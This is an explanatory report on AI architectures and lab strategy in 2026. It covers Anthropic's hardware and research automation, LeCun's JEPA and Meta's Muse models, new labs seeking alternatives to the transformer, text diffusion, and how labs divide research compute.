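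Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems with measurable results. Anthropic is therefore not the only lab doing this kind of research, and it has released its code and versions of the tool for open models. Interpretability has made Claude easier to debug and monitor, but the training environments are a simpler explanation for its coding scores.

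### Three kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processors. In October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million TPUs while continuing to use the other two. Using all three lets it buy capacity wherever it is available and bargain over the price.

The drawback is that every operation in the model has to run correctly and fast on all three. In September 2025 Anthropic described a fault that arose only on TPUs, where a compiler handled some numbers at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so the most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Choosing a token is a routine step, so an unusual kind of layer would presumably create more opportunities for such faults.

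A standard transformer keeps this problem manageable because most of its computation is large matrix multiplications, which all three kinds of chip do well. Google's Griffin team had to write special code to make a recurrent layer fast just on TPUs, and Anthropic might have to write three versions, one for each kind of chip. That gives Anthropic a reason to prefer standard components, though it has not disclosed whether this affected Claude's design. Hardware variety can't by itself explain why the whole industry uses transformers, since Google and DeepSeek use them too and each designs for a narrower range of hardware. It may also matter less to Anthropic as Claude gets better at writing such code.

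### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

A lab that is good at coding agents can use them to build its next model. Citing Anthropic's securities filing, Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures show how much the work has changed, but they don't measure how much faster Claude improves, because more code is not always better and many experiments have to wait for chips.

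Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

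To get these figures, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The result would be too high if the model overestimated its own contribution or if the records left out informal human work, such as a conversation about which idea to try. The rise since February is probably real, because a constant bias is very unlikely to produce an increase from less than 1% to 26%.

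Even if the 26% figure is accurate, its effect on speed is uncertain. If it represents 26% of the researchers' time, and Claude cut that time to zero with everything else unchanged, the company would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller if supervision takes long or computing power is the bottleneck. Outside Anthropic, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

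If AI does speed up research substantially, a small lead could grow, especially if better algorithms drive most of the progress, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, believes. But OpenAI and Google also have strong coding models, so Anthropic gains on those companies only to the extent that its own models are better or it uses them better.

Outsiders can hardly check this at present. The evaluation organisation METR examined the question with access to internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace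 of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations lasting access to its systems and data, and to let them monitor figures such as the 26%.

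## Meta: an alternative branch that left the company

Anthropic concentrates on one family of language models. Meta built the Llama language models, but its chief AI scientist for about 12 years was Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of such models. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, does not believe that language models can reach human-level intelligence. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he now develops at his own company after leaving Meta in late 2025. Meta, meanwhile, has spent billions on new language models called Muse.

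### Predicting a representation

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as animals and humans. He proposed a world model, a part of the system that predicts how a situation will develop and how an action would change it, so that the system can plan. The world model should learn mostly by watching, which makes video the natural training material.

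Video is hard to predict in full. Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day. Its path is predictable, but the movement of the leaves is not. If a pixel among the leaves will be black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, a model that minimises squared error does best by predicting grey (0.5), and its average squared error stays at 0.25 however long it trains. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it can give two possible next words a probability of 50% each. No model can list a probability for every possible next frame. Video generators avoid this by producing one plausible outcome, but they still have to generate every leaf.

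A JEPA model predicts a representation of the missing content instead of the content itself. An encoder turns the video into vectors, and because nobody requires it to reproduce the picture, it can keep the ball's position and leave out the leaves. For video, the training objective is to minimise

‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where y is the full video and x is the same video with some patches removed. The encoder E turns x into vectors, and the predictor P uses these and the positions m of the missing patches to predict the patches' vectors. A second encoder, Ē, computes the correct vectors from the full video. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences over the missing patches.

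This objective has a trivial solution, called collapse. If both encoders output the vector (1, 1) for every video, the predictor can reach zero loss by always outputting (1, 1), but the model has learned nothing. Next-token prediction can't fail this way because its targets are words from the training text, which the model cannot change.

JEPA models usually avoid collapse by treating the two encoders differently. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the loss but treats the output of Ē as fixed, so it can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Ē is a slow-moving copy of E. After each step, its parameters become a weighted average, for example 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times those of E. This works in practice, but the trivial solution still exists. Other versions add penalties to the loss, such as one for vectors that hardly vary between inputs. Mila, a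 research institute in Montreal, reports that in tests of one such system, EB-JEPA, each penalty was important for preventing collapse.

### What JEPA models can do

I-JEPA, from January 2023, learns from still images. It hides four blocks, each covering 15 to 20% of the picture, and predicts their representations from what is left. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) describes a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which the researchers froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its output. I-JEPA got 79.3% right, compared with 77.2% for a network of the same size that had learned to reconstruct hidden pixels and took more than ten times as much computation to train. I-JEPA also did better than the pixel method at recognising plant and animal species (47.6% against 32.9%), but a method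 that compares altered copies of each image reached 57.3%.

V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, has a billion-parameter encoder and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues tested it on recognition, prediction and controlling a robot arm (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

| Test | V-JEPA 2 | Strongest rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising movements (Something-Something v2) | 77.3% | 69.7% (InternVideo2) |
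| Predicting a cook's next action, five guesses (Epic-Kitchens-100) | 39.7% | 27.6% (PlausiVL) |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 85.1% | 88.0% (SigLIP2) |
| Robot picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% (Octo) |
| The same with a box | 65% | 10% (Octo) |

The lead on movements shrinks to 5.6 points when V-JEPA 2 uses the same lower video resolution as the competing model. The kitchen result is more impressive because PlausiVL contains a language model and has 8 billion parameters.

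For the robot tests, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot video. The robot receives a picture of the goal. For each of 800 possible movements, the model predicts the resulting representation and compares it with that of the goal. It then samples new movements close to the best ones. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement and the process starts again. Each choice took 16 seconds. Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, took four minutes per movement and never completed the pick-and-place task.

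These robot results come from only ten attempts per task in each of two laboratories. The model also needed pictures of two intermediate goals to pick up and place objects. The researchers tried several camera positions to find one that worked well. The results make a good case for planning with representations, but none of the tests resembled writing a program or a legal brief. To answer questions about videos, Assran and colleagues had to attach V-JEPA 2 to a language model.

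Both systems use transformers throughout. The encoders and predictors are vision transformers, V-JEPA 2 uses rotary position embeddings, and its robot predictor has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. LeCun's group at Meta therefore chose the same kind of network as the rest of the industry. He disagrees mainly about what the network should learn to predict.

### LeCun's case against next-token prediction

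LeCun's best-known argument, which he has made in talks since 2023, is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The small risk of error at each token compounds, as it does over the steps of a coding agent. With an e of 0.1%, only 0.005% of answers would still be correct after 10,000 tokens. So a model that writes one token at a time should become useless on long tasks, even if the risk per token is small.

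The formula assumes that the model can never repair a mistake, but reasoning models have done so. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to correct itself, and its scores rose as its chains of thought grew longer. With a fixed e, the scores should have fallen. Language models have since proved new mathematical results and completed programming projects that require hundreds of steps. The argument also applies to LeCun's own approach. V-JEPA 2's robot predictor feeds its predictions back in as input to predict several steps ahead, and Assran and colleagues list accumulating errors among its limitations.

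LeCun's other, stronger argument is that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A system trained only on text may also lack a usable model of the world. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with a language model trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. The model gave plausible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, as though it had no map. The article also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who has doubts about the alternative because researchers don't agree on what a world model should represent.

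The leading labs have partly met this objection by training on images, sound and video as well as text, but Google's tests with simple questions showed that their models still make many visual mistakes. LeCun also insists that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. A programming agent can often do without this because it can run the code, read the error message and undo the change, whereas a robot can't undo knocking a glass off a table. This may be why JEPA's best results are in video and robotics, while language models have advanced fastest in programming and mathematics.

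LeCun accepts that language models are useful for writing code and finding information. But according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he still considered them a dead end in July 2026.

### From Llama 4 to AMI Labs

FAIR, the research group that LeCun founded at Meta in 2013, worked on JEPA and produced the first Llama model in 2023. A product group then took over Llama. Critics widely panned Llama 4, which came out in April 2025 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta was also accused of training the model on test questions, which one of its AI executives denied at the time (Fortune, 2026).

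Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by starting again with new people. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang. CNET's *Meta Unveils New AI Model Developed by Costly, New Superintelligence Labs* reports that Wang's new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, recruited staff from other AI companies at high cost. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI organisation, some of them at FAIR, but spared the team building its next large models. LeCun announced his departure the following month.

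LeCun is executive chairman of his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it has raised $1.03 billion. The article also covers May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle, which included a mathematical proof about the JEPA objective and experiments showing that current models remain brittle. AMI has not announced a product. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, who helped lead the work on V-JEPA 2, called this a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

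### The Muse models

Meta's new group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the group had spent nine months rebuilding pretraining, with changes to the architecture, optimiser and data. Meta fitted scaling laws to small models and calculated that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Meta did not say how the architecture had changed.

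The rest of the recipe is also familiar. Muse Spark learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for long thinking. On some tests, such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved further by extending its solutions again. The Decoder reported that Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, which put Meta back in the top five. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at programming and long tasks.

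#### What is known of their design

Muse Spark was closed at first, but Meta returned to open weights in August with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka finds it most similar to Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and no mixture of experts, and three of every four layers limit attention to a window. Its 32 query heads share only two sets of keys and values, so each token takes 52 KiB in the KV cache, less than a sixth of the standard 80-layer example.

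Glimmer, Meta's first open model after LeCun left, did not use his JEPA method even for vision. Hugging Face describes its vision encoder as a network of 2 billion parameters modelled on the Perception Encoder, another Meta design, which learns by matching images with text. In the V-JEPA 2 tests, the Perception Encoder scored far below V-JEPA 2 at recognising movements (55.4% to 77.3%) but higher on photographs. That made it a sensible choice for a model that mostly reads screenshots, charts and documents.

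In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a limit of a million tokens. The active share is 5.1%, close to DeepSeek V3's 5.5%.

#### How Muse Wonder compares

Meta's strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, came out on 12 October 2026. Meta keeps their weights and architecture secret. The table combines figures from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026), Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026) and The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026).

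| Test | Meta | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 56 (Full) | 58 | 53 |
| Long programming tasks (DeepSWE) | 79.0 (Full) | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| Remembering earlier conversations (MemoryBench) | 85.6 (Wonder) | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Programming (ProgramBench) | 50.0 (Wonder) | 70.5 | – |

MemoryBench is Meta's own test, so the lead there counts for less. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026) points out that most of Meta's first places belong to the Full version, available only to subscribers of Meta's programming tool. The version that other companies can build on beats all three rivals on just 4 of the 14 tests in Meta's table. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, Muse Wonder scored only about half as high as Claude Fable 5.2.

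Even so, Meta had recovered quickly from Llama 4. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes part of the progress to larger pretrained models. Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar kinds of task than an earlier Muse model would be expected to if the two had scored the same on familiar ones. If that holds up outside Meta's own tests, it is further evidence against LeCun's position, because it suggests that a bigger version of the common recipe also generalises better.

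### Whether Meta gave up too early

The simplest defence of Meta is that its language models had become uncompetitive and JEPA could not fix that. V-JEPA 2 recognises movements and guides a robot arm, while Meta's customers want an assistant that can write, program and use a computer. Meta rebuilt its language models using the common recipe and was competitive again within about a year. By then, it had researched JEPA for more than three years without turning it into an important product. AMI Labs, which has a billion dollars and no other business, has not announced one either.

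But Meta did not need to drop JEPA to pay for Muse. Assran and colleagues estimate that training the largest version of V-JEPA 2 took about 60,000 chip-hours, or seven years on a single graphics processor. DeepSeek V3, an inexpensive language model, took 45 times as many hours on faster chips. JEPA didn't cause Llama 4's problems either, since a different group built Llama 4, and the tenfold improvement in Muse Spark suggests that Meta had carried out the common recipe poorly. Meta could have fixed that and kept a small, cheap line of research that might one day matter a great deal for robots or its smart glasses. But money may not have been enough to keep LeCun at a company that had put its main effort into an approach he considered a dead end.

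Nobody has trained a JEPA model at close to Muse's scale, so Muse's success is not evidence that JEPA would have failed at that scale. The gains from scale so far are mixed. Going from 300 million to a billion parameters raised V-JEPA 2's average on six recognition tasks by only 1.5 points, but raised its score for predicting a cook's next action from 32.7% to 38.0%. A larger test now depends on AMI Labs and its investors. If that test succeeds, Meta still has the published V-JEPA 2 code and far more chips than AMI. Rivals followed OpenAI's o1 quickly, which suggests that Meta could catch up, although it would have to do so without LeCun and Rabbat.

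## New companies founded to look beyond the common recipe

Like LeCun, Jerry Tworek left a large lab over the direction of its research. Tworek, who ran OpenAI's reasoning team and helped create o1, announced his departure on 5 January 2026. In a podcast interview later that month, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), he said that high-risk research had become hard to do at OpenAI and that the large AI companies as a whole had grown conservative. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, his complaint is that the major labs all optimise the same transformer technology and that most users can't tell their best models apart.

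Tworek gives several causes. Each lab has to keep showing a strong model to hold its users and justify its spending on chips, which favours work that improves the next release. Teams have fixed responsibilities, so research that spans several teams is hard to organise. Pay has also become so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail.

The last cause is the least certain, since failure is easier to bear for people who are already rich. OpenAI's o1 is a partial counterexample to the whole account, because the company funded the work for years before it had decisive evidence. But that work began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it also fits Tworek's description of OpenAI as a company that has changed.

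### Core Automation

Tworek co-founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, a specialist in optimisers who had worked on Google's Gemini. The company wants to develop new learning algorithms and an architecture that scales better than the transformer, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Axios (2026) reported in August that it was seeking up to $500 million.

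Tworek and Anil argue that a model has to keep learning after release. Today's models have fixed parameters once training ends. An agent that spends a week learning how a company's software works can keep what it learned only as text, which it has to reread the next time. Continual learning would update the model's parameters instead.

The main obstacle is that new training can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, in the small memory that stored three people's ages, correcting Carl's entry also changed Anna's and Ben's. Training a separate model for each customer would also take more storage, because a server now uses one copy of the parameters for all its users. A model the size of DeepSeek V3 would need up to 671 GB per customer at 8 bits per parameter, so developers would have to confine the learning to a small part of the network.

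They also argue that a fixed number of layers limits how much a model can compute before it writes a token. A chain of thought gets around this limit, but it passes only the chosen token from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, as in V3, that token carries at most 17 bits, while the vector it came from has 7,168 entries. A network that could run its layers again on the vector itself would not have to reduce its intermediate results to tokens. This idea is old, and one version, the Universal Transformer, did poorly in Google's 2021 tests.

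Neither founder insists on discarding the transformer entirely. Tworek told Core Memory that it could still be improved, but found new architectures more interesting.

The company also wants to automate much of a lab's routine work. Sacra, which collects data on private companies, describes researchers handing a repetitive task, such as setting up experiments or debugging, to an agent and using its mistakes to improve the next version. Anthropic and OpenAI are also automating their research, with stronger models, so this part of the plan is less distinctive. Core Automation's launch announcement set out aims but no experimental results.

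### Ilya Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*, that the industry had "more companies than ideas by quite a bit." He explained that scaling is a low-risk investment, because a company that adds data and computing power to pretraining knows it will get a better model, while one that has researchers look for something new may get nothing. He thinks the period of low-risk scaling is ending because pretraining data is finite.

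Sutskever's deeper objection is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a student who becomes good at it after 100 hours to have the better career. Labs build training environments that resemble the benchmarks, so a model can score well on the benchmarks and still reintroduce a bug it has just fixed.

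One remedy discussed in the interview is a value function, which estimates during a task how well it is going. With the method behind R1, a model that follows a bad idea for 1,000 steps learns nothing until the final answer is graded. A value function could provide a training signal when the model abandons the idea, making the original choice less likely in future. Sutskever expects this to save computation but not to fix generalisation, and he declined to describe the principle that might.

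Flapping Airplanes, another new company, is working on the same weakness. The Decoder reports that the company may replace gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters, and that it estimates people need 100,000 to a million times less data than current models. The estimate is plausible for text alone. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, about 330,000 times the 100 million words a person might hear while growing up. But LeCun also counts what children see, and the gap then disappears. Critics of the common recipe disagree about whether models need a better learning algorithm or better data.

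SSI's progress is almost impossible to judge. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts its funding at about $8 billion and its staff at roughly 50, and finds no model, product or paper in more than two years. A rumoured launch in August 2026 did not happen. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested in July after seeing some of the secret research, and that it pointed to significant milestones. The investment and Nvidia's comments are some evidence of progress, though Nvidia also gains a large customer for its chips.

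### Llion Jones and Sakana AI

Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer at Google, is chief technology officer of Sakana AI in Tokyo. Jones thinks the transformer's success has hurt the field by taking away the research freedom that produced it and making its faults too easy to ignore. *The Post-Transformer Era*, a newsletter article, quotes Jones as calling the result a "local minimum", a position from which every small step looks worse even though something better lies further away.

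In September 2026 Sakana AI (2026) announced a Frontier Intelligence Group to look for alternatives. Sakana wants its members to do research that nobody else would do, without pressure to raise benchmark scores, and accepts that a new approach may do worse at first. The transformer's history gives some support to this, since on the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the LSTM would beat the transformer at very small scales. However, most ideas that do worse in small tests are just worse, and patience alone doesn't help a lab identify the exceptions.

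The group's best-known design, the Continuous Thought Machine, runs for a series of internal steps on the same input. Each artificial neuron has its own small network, which processes the neuron's recent history. The machine then represents information by how pairs of neurons vary together. In the simplest form, the value for neurons i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = Σₜ zᵢ(t) zⱼ(t)

where z(t) is a neuron's output at internal step t. Two neurons with outputs of 1, −1, 1 get a value of 3. If the second produces 1, 1, −1 instead, the value is −1, although its outputs are the same numbers in a different order. The machine can stop early on an easy input and continue on a hard one. Sakana's original tests covered tasks such as mazes and photographs, not large-scale language modelling.

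Another project changes how a network learns. In ordinary training, the error signal travels back from the output through every layer. Predictive coding lets each layer adjust itself using only signals from its neighbours, which could make it easier to spread training over many processors. Earlier versions failed in very deep networks, but Sakana reports training networks with up to 1,000 layers. A network can be deep but still small, so this doesn't show that the method could train a large language model.

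Sakana and NVIDIA wrote code that lets graphics processors skip inactive neurons in a transformer, which saves time, memory and energy. Of the projects Sakana highlights, this is the least radical and the only one with demonstrated gains in billion-parameter language models.

### Pathway

Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, shares Core Automation's concern with memory and reasoning. She argues in an interview, *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), that writing out a chain of thought is a poor way to reason and that transformers are badly suited to learning from experience. Pathway's 2025 design, Dragon Hatchling, strengthens the connection between two artificial neurons when they are active together, which is mathematically close to linear attention. Pathway reported that Dragon Hatchling matched a GPT-2-type transformer at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

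Its successor, BDH-CQ, has 150 million parameters and reasons in vectors instead of words. Pathway tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports Pathway's claim that BDH-CQ costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. But the OpenAI model can also write programs and answer questions on most subjects. The result is evidence that a small model can do one kind of reasoning cheaply, but it is weaker evidence that Pathway's design would outperform other designs of the same size.

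### Text diffusion

*The Post-Transformer Era* also lists text diffusion among the designs competing to replace the transformer. This is misleading because diffusion changes the training objective and the order in which a model generates text, and most text diffusion models still consist of transformer layers.

Image generators made diffusion popular. They learn to remove noise from a picture and can then start from pure noise. Words have no equivalent of a slightly blurred pixel, so many text models use masking instead. LLaDA, an open model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, learns as follows. The program draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token of a training text with probability t. The transformer then predicts all the hidden tokens, and training minimises

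L = −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens xᵢ. At t = 0.1, about 100 tokens of a 1,000-token text are hidden, and at t = 0.9 about 900. Dividing by t keeps the lightly masked texts from counting for less. The layers also drop the mask that normally stops a token from using later ones, so every token can draw on the text on both sides.

To write an answer, the model starts with every word hidden. Suppose a user asks what happened in the storm and the answer has six words. At each step the model predicts every missing word but keeps only the two predictions it gives the highest probability.

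| Step | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Start | ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ |
| 1 | The ___ ___ ___ ___ rain |
| 2 | The bridge ___ after ___ rain |
| 3 | The bridge closed after heavy rain |

An ordinary model would need six steps. A model that fills in several words per step needs fewer, but it chooses each word without knowing the others it is choosing in that step. If "heavy rain" and "strong winds" were equally likely endings and the model filled in both words at once, half the results would be "heavy winds" or "strong rain". Filling in fewer words per step avoids such errors but is slower.

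The speed comes from using the chip's spare capacity for arithmetic. A chip that generates one token at a time for a single user spends most of its time reading parameters from memory. A diffusion model that completes a block of 32 tokens in 8 steps reads the parameters 8 times instead of 32, but it does about 8 times as much arithmetic because it processes all 32 tokens at every step. A server handling many users at once has less spare capacity for arithmetic, so the advantage shrinks.

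Caching is also harder because a token's keys and values can change whenever the model fills in a later token. Newer models therefore write blocks from left to right, much as ordinary language models write tokens, and use diffusion only within each block, so they can cache the finished blocks.

The table gives results that the developers reported. The speeds come from different hardware and tasks, so they are not a ranking.

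| Model | Parameters | Tokens per second | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA (February 2025) | 8 billion | – | 65.9 on the broad exam MMLU; Llama 3 8B scored 65.4 |
| Mercury Coder Small (Inception, February 2025) | Undisclosed | 737 | Similar to other fast programming models |
| Gemini Diffusion (Google, May 2025) | Undisclosed | 1,479 | 40.4% on GPQA science questions; Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 56.5% |
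| LLaDA2.0-flash (Ant Group, late 2025) | 100 billion | 535 | Similar to Qwen3-30B, an ordinary transformer |
| Mercury 2 (Inception, February 2026) | Undisclosed | 1,009 | 73.6% on GPQA; o1 scored 77.3% in 2024 |

Gemini Diffusion did about as well as Flash-Lite on several programming tests, so it was not weaker at everything. Google's speed figure excludes a 0.84-second delay before each answer. Inception, founded by the Stanford professor Stefano Ermon and colleagues, advertised Mercury as up to ten times as fast as competing models. Ant Group's comparison is more informative because it includes Ling-flash-2.0, an ordinary model of the same size and family, which generated 256 tokens per second. In that comparison, diffusion roughly doubled the speed. LLaDA2.1, from February 2026, can also correct words it has already filled in, and reached 892 tokens per second on one programming test.

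In Anthropic's experiment, Claude planned a rhyme in advance, which counts against another argument for diffusion, that a model writing from left to right can't plan ahead. Diffusion has a clearer advantage when text must fit between two existing passages, as in editing a program.

Ant Group built LLaDA2.0 by converting an ordinary language model rather than training one from scratch. Google's DiffusionGemma likewise builds on Gemma 4. Companies can therefore adopt diffusion without giving up their investment in pretraining, which makes it one of the easiest alternatives for a large lab to try.

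### Whether small labs can prove an alternative

The new companies differ in how much of the recipe they want to replace and how much they have shown.

| Company | What it wants to change | Largest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Core Automation | Network, learning algorithm, learning after deployment, organisation of research | None known |
| SSI | Generalisation and learning after deployment; method secret | None |
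| Flapping Airplanes | Objective and learning algorithm | None known |
| Sakana AI | Network and learning algorithm | Billion-parameter models, for faster transformers |
| Pathway | Network, reasoning without words, learning after deployment | 1 billion parameters |
| Inception | Objective and order of writing | Commercial models of undisclosed size |

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is one of the companies that want to change the training objective. None of these companies has published evidence that a replacement for the transformer works at the scale of a frontier model.

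Patel said the transformer won acceptance because it kept working as researchers gave it more computing power, and he asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that important ideas have needed little hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he co-invented in 2012, used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. SSI had raised $3 billion by then and had no customers to serve, so it could put nearly all of its chips into research. Patel replied that OpenAI was estimated to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever objected that large labs divide this among many projects.

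The comparison with 2017 leaves out how much more computation it now takes to compete. Training DeepSeek V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 160,000 times as many as the big transformer of 2017. A small experiment can still show that an idea is promising, but it can no longer produce the world's best system.

A well-funded new lab could afford to compare one new design with a transformer at a serious scale. V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, so the $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised would pay for about 30 such runs if the company spent nothing on anything else. It could not afford to test dozens of ideas this way, or to also pay for the data, training environments and repeated attempts behind a competitive product. SSI now wants more hardware, and NVIDIA (2026) announced that its partnership with SSI would increase the lab's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said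 the company had research "worthy of scaling up."

New labs can find it harder to get chips and keep staff than to raise money. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, write that established labs order so many chips that Nvidia gives them priority. These labs also offer more cash, and shares that employees can sell sooner. Thinking Machines, a new lab that had raised about $2 billion, lost at least five researchers within days in January 2026, most of them to OpenAI. SSI's co-founder Daniel Gross had already left for Meta. High pay, which Tworek says may discourage risky research inside the large labs, also draws people away from the companies founded to do that research.

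The incumbents can reply that the recipe is still improving. Since Sutskever predicted that it would stall, their models have proved new mathematical results and become much better at long programming tasks. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's small training runs, better model recipes raised efficiency by about 24% a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a rival design that takes two years to develop would have to be about 1.5 times as efficient as today's designs to match the incumbents' by then. That is a small gain for a real breakthrough, but the estimate leaves out the labs' private data and their progress in reinforcement learning.

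A breakthrough might not keep a new company ahead for long either. Sutskever expects that rivals would not immediately understand how it worked, but would see that something different was possible and start looking for it. One rival, Google, already has a financial interest in SSI's research through its parent company, Alphabet, which has invested in SSI. The Decoder reports that Google also supplies SSI with chips.

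## How labs divide effort between the known recipe and new ideas

Tworek's criticism that the large labs have grown conservative is about how they divide money, chips and people. The organisation theorist James March introduced the usual terms for such choices in a 1991 article. Exploitation means improving what an organisation already does well, and exploration means searching for something different. March argued that exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from their recent results tend to do more and more of it. This works until the old method stops improving, when the organisation may have nothing to replace it with.

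In a frontier lab, choosing better data for the next transformer is exploitation, while developing a network without attention, or a model that keeps learning after release, is exploration. Many projects fall in between. Moonshot's linear attention, for example, was a new component in a model that otherwise followed the common recipe.

### What research computing pays for

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch started from press reports about investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion.

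Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went into the final training runs for released models, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. The middle values of Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5 are about 63,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour, or roughly $390 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made a similar calculation for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

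| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its Hailuo video models, and would be about 12% without them. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it rented. All three shares measure spending, but chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or wait for each other, so they perform fewer operations per dollar. If OpenAI's final runs used chips twice as efficiently as its other research, their 10% of the spending would have bought 18% of the operations.

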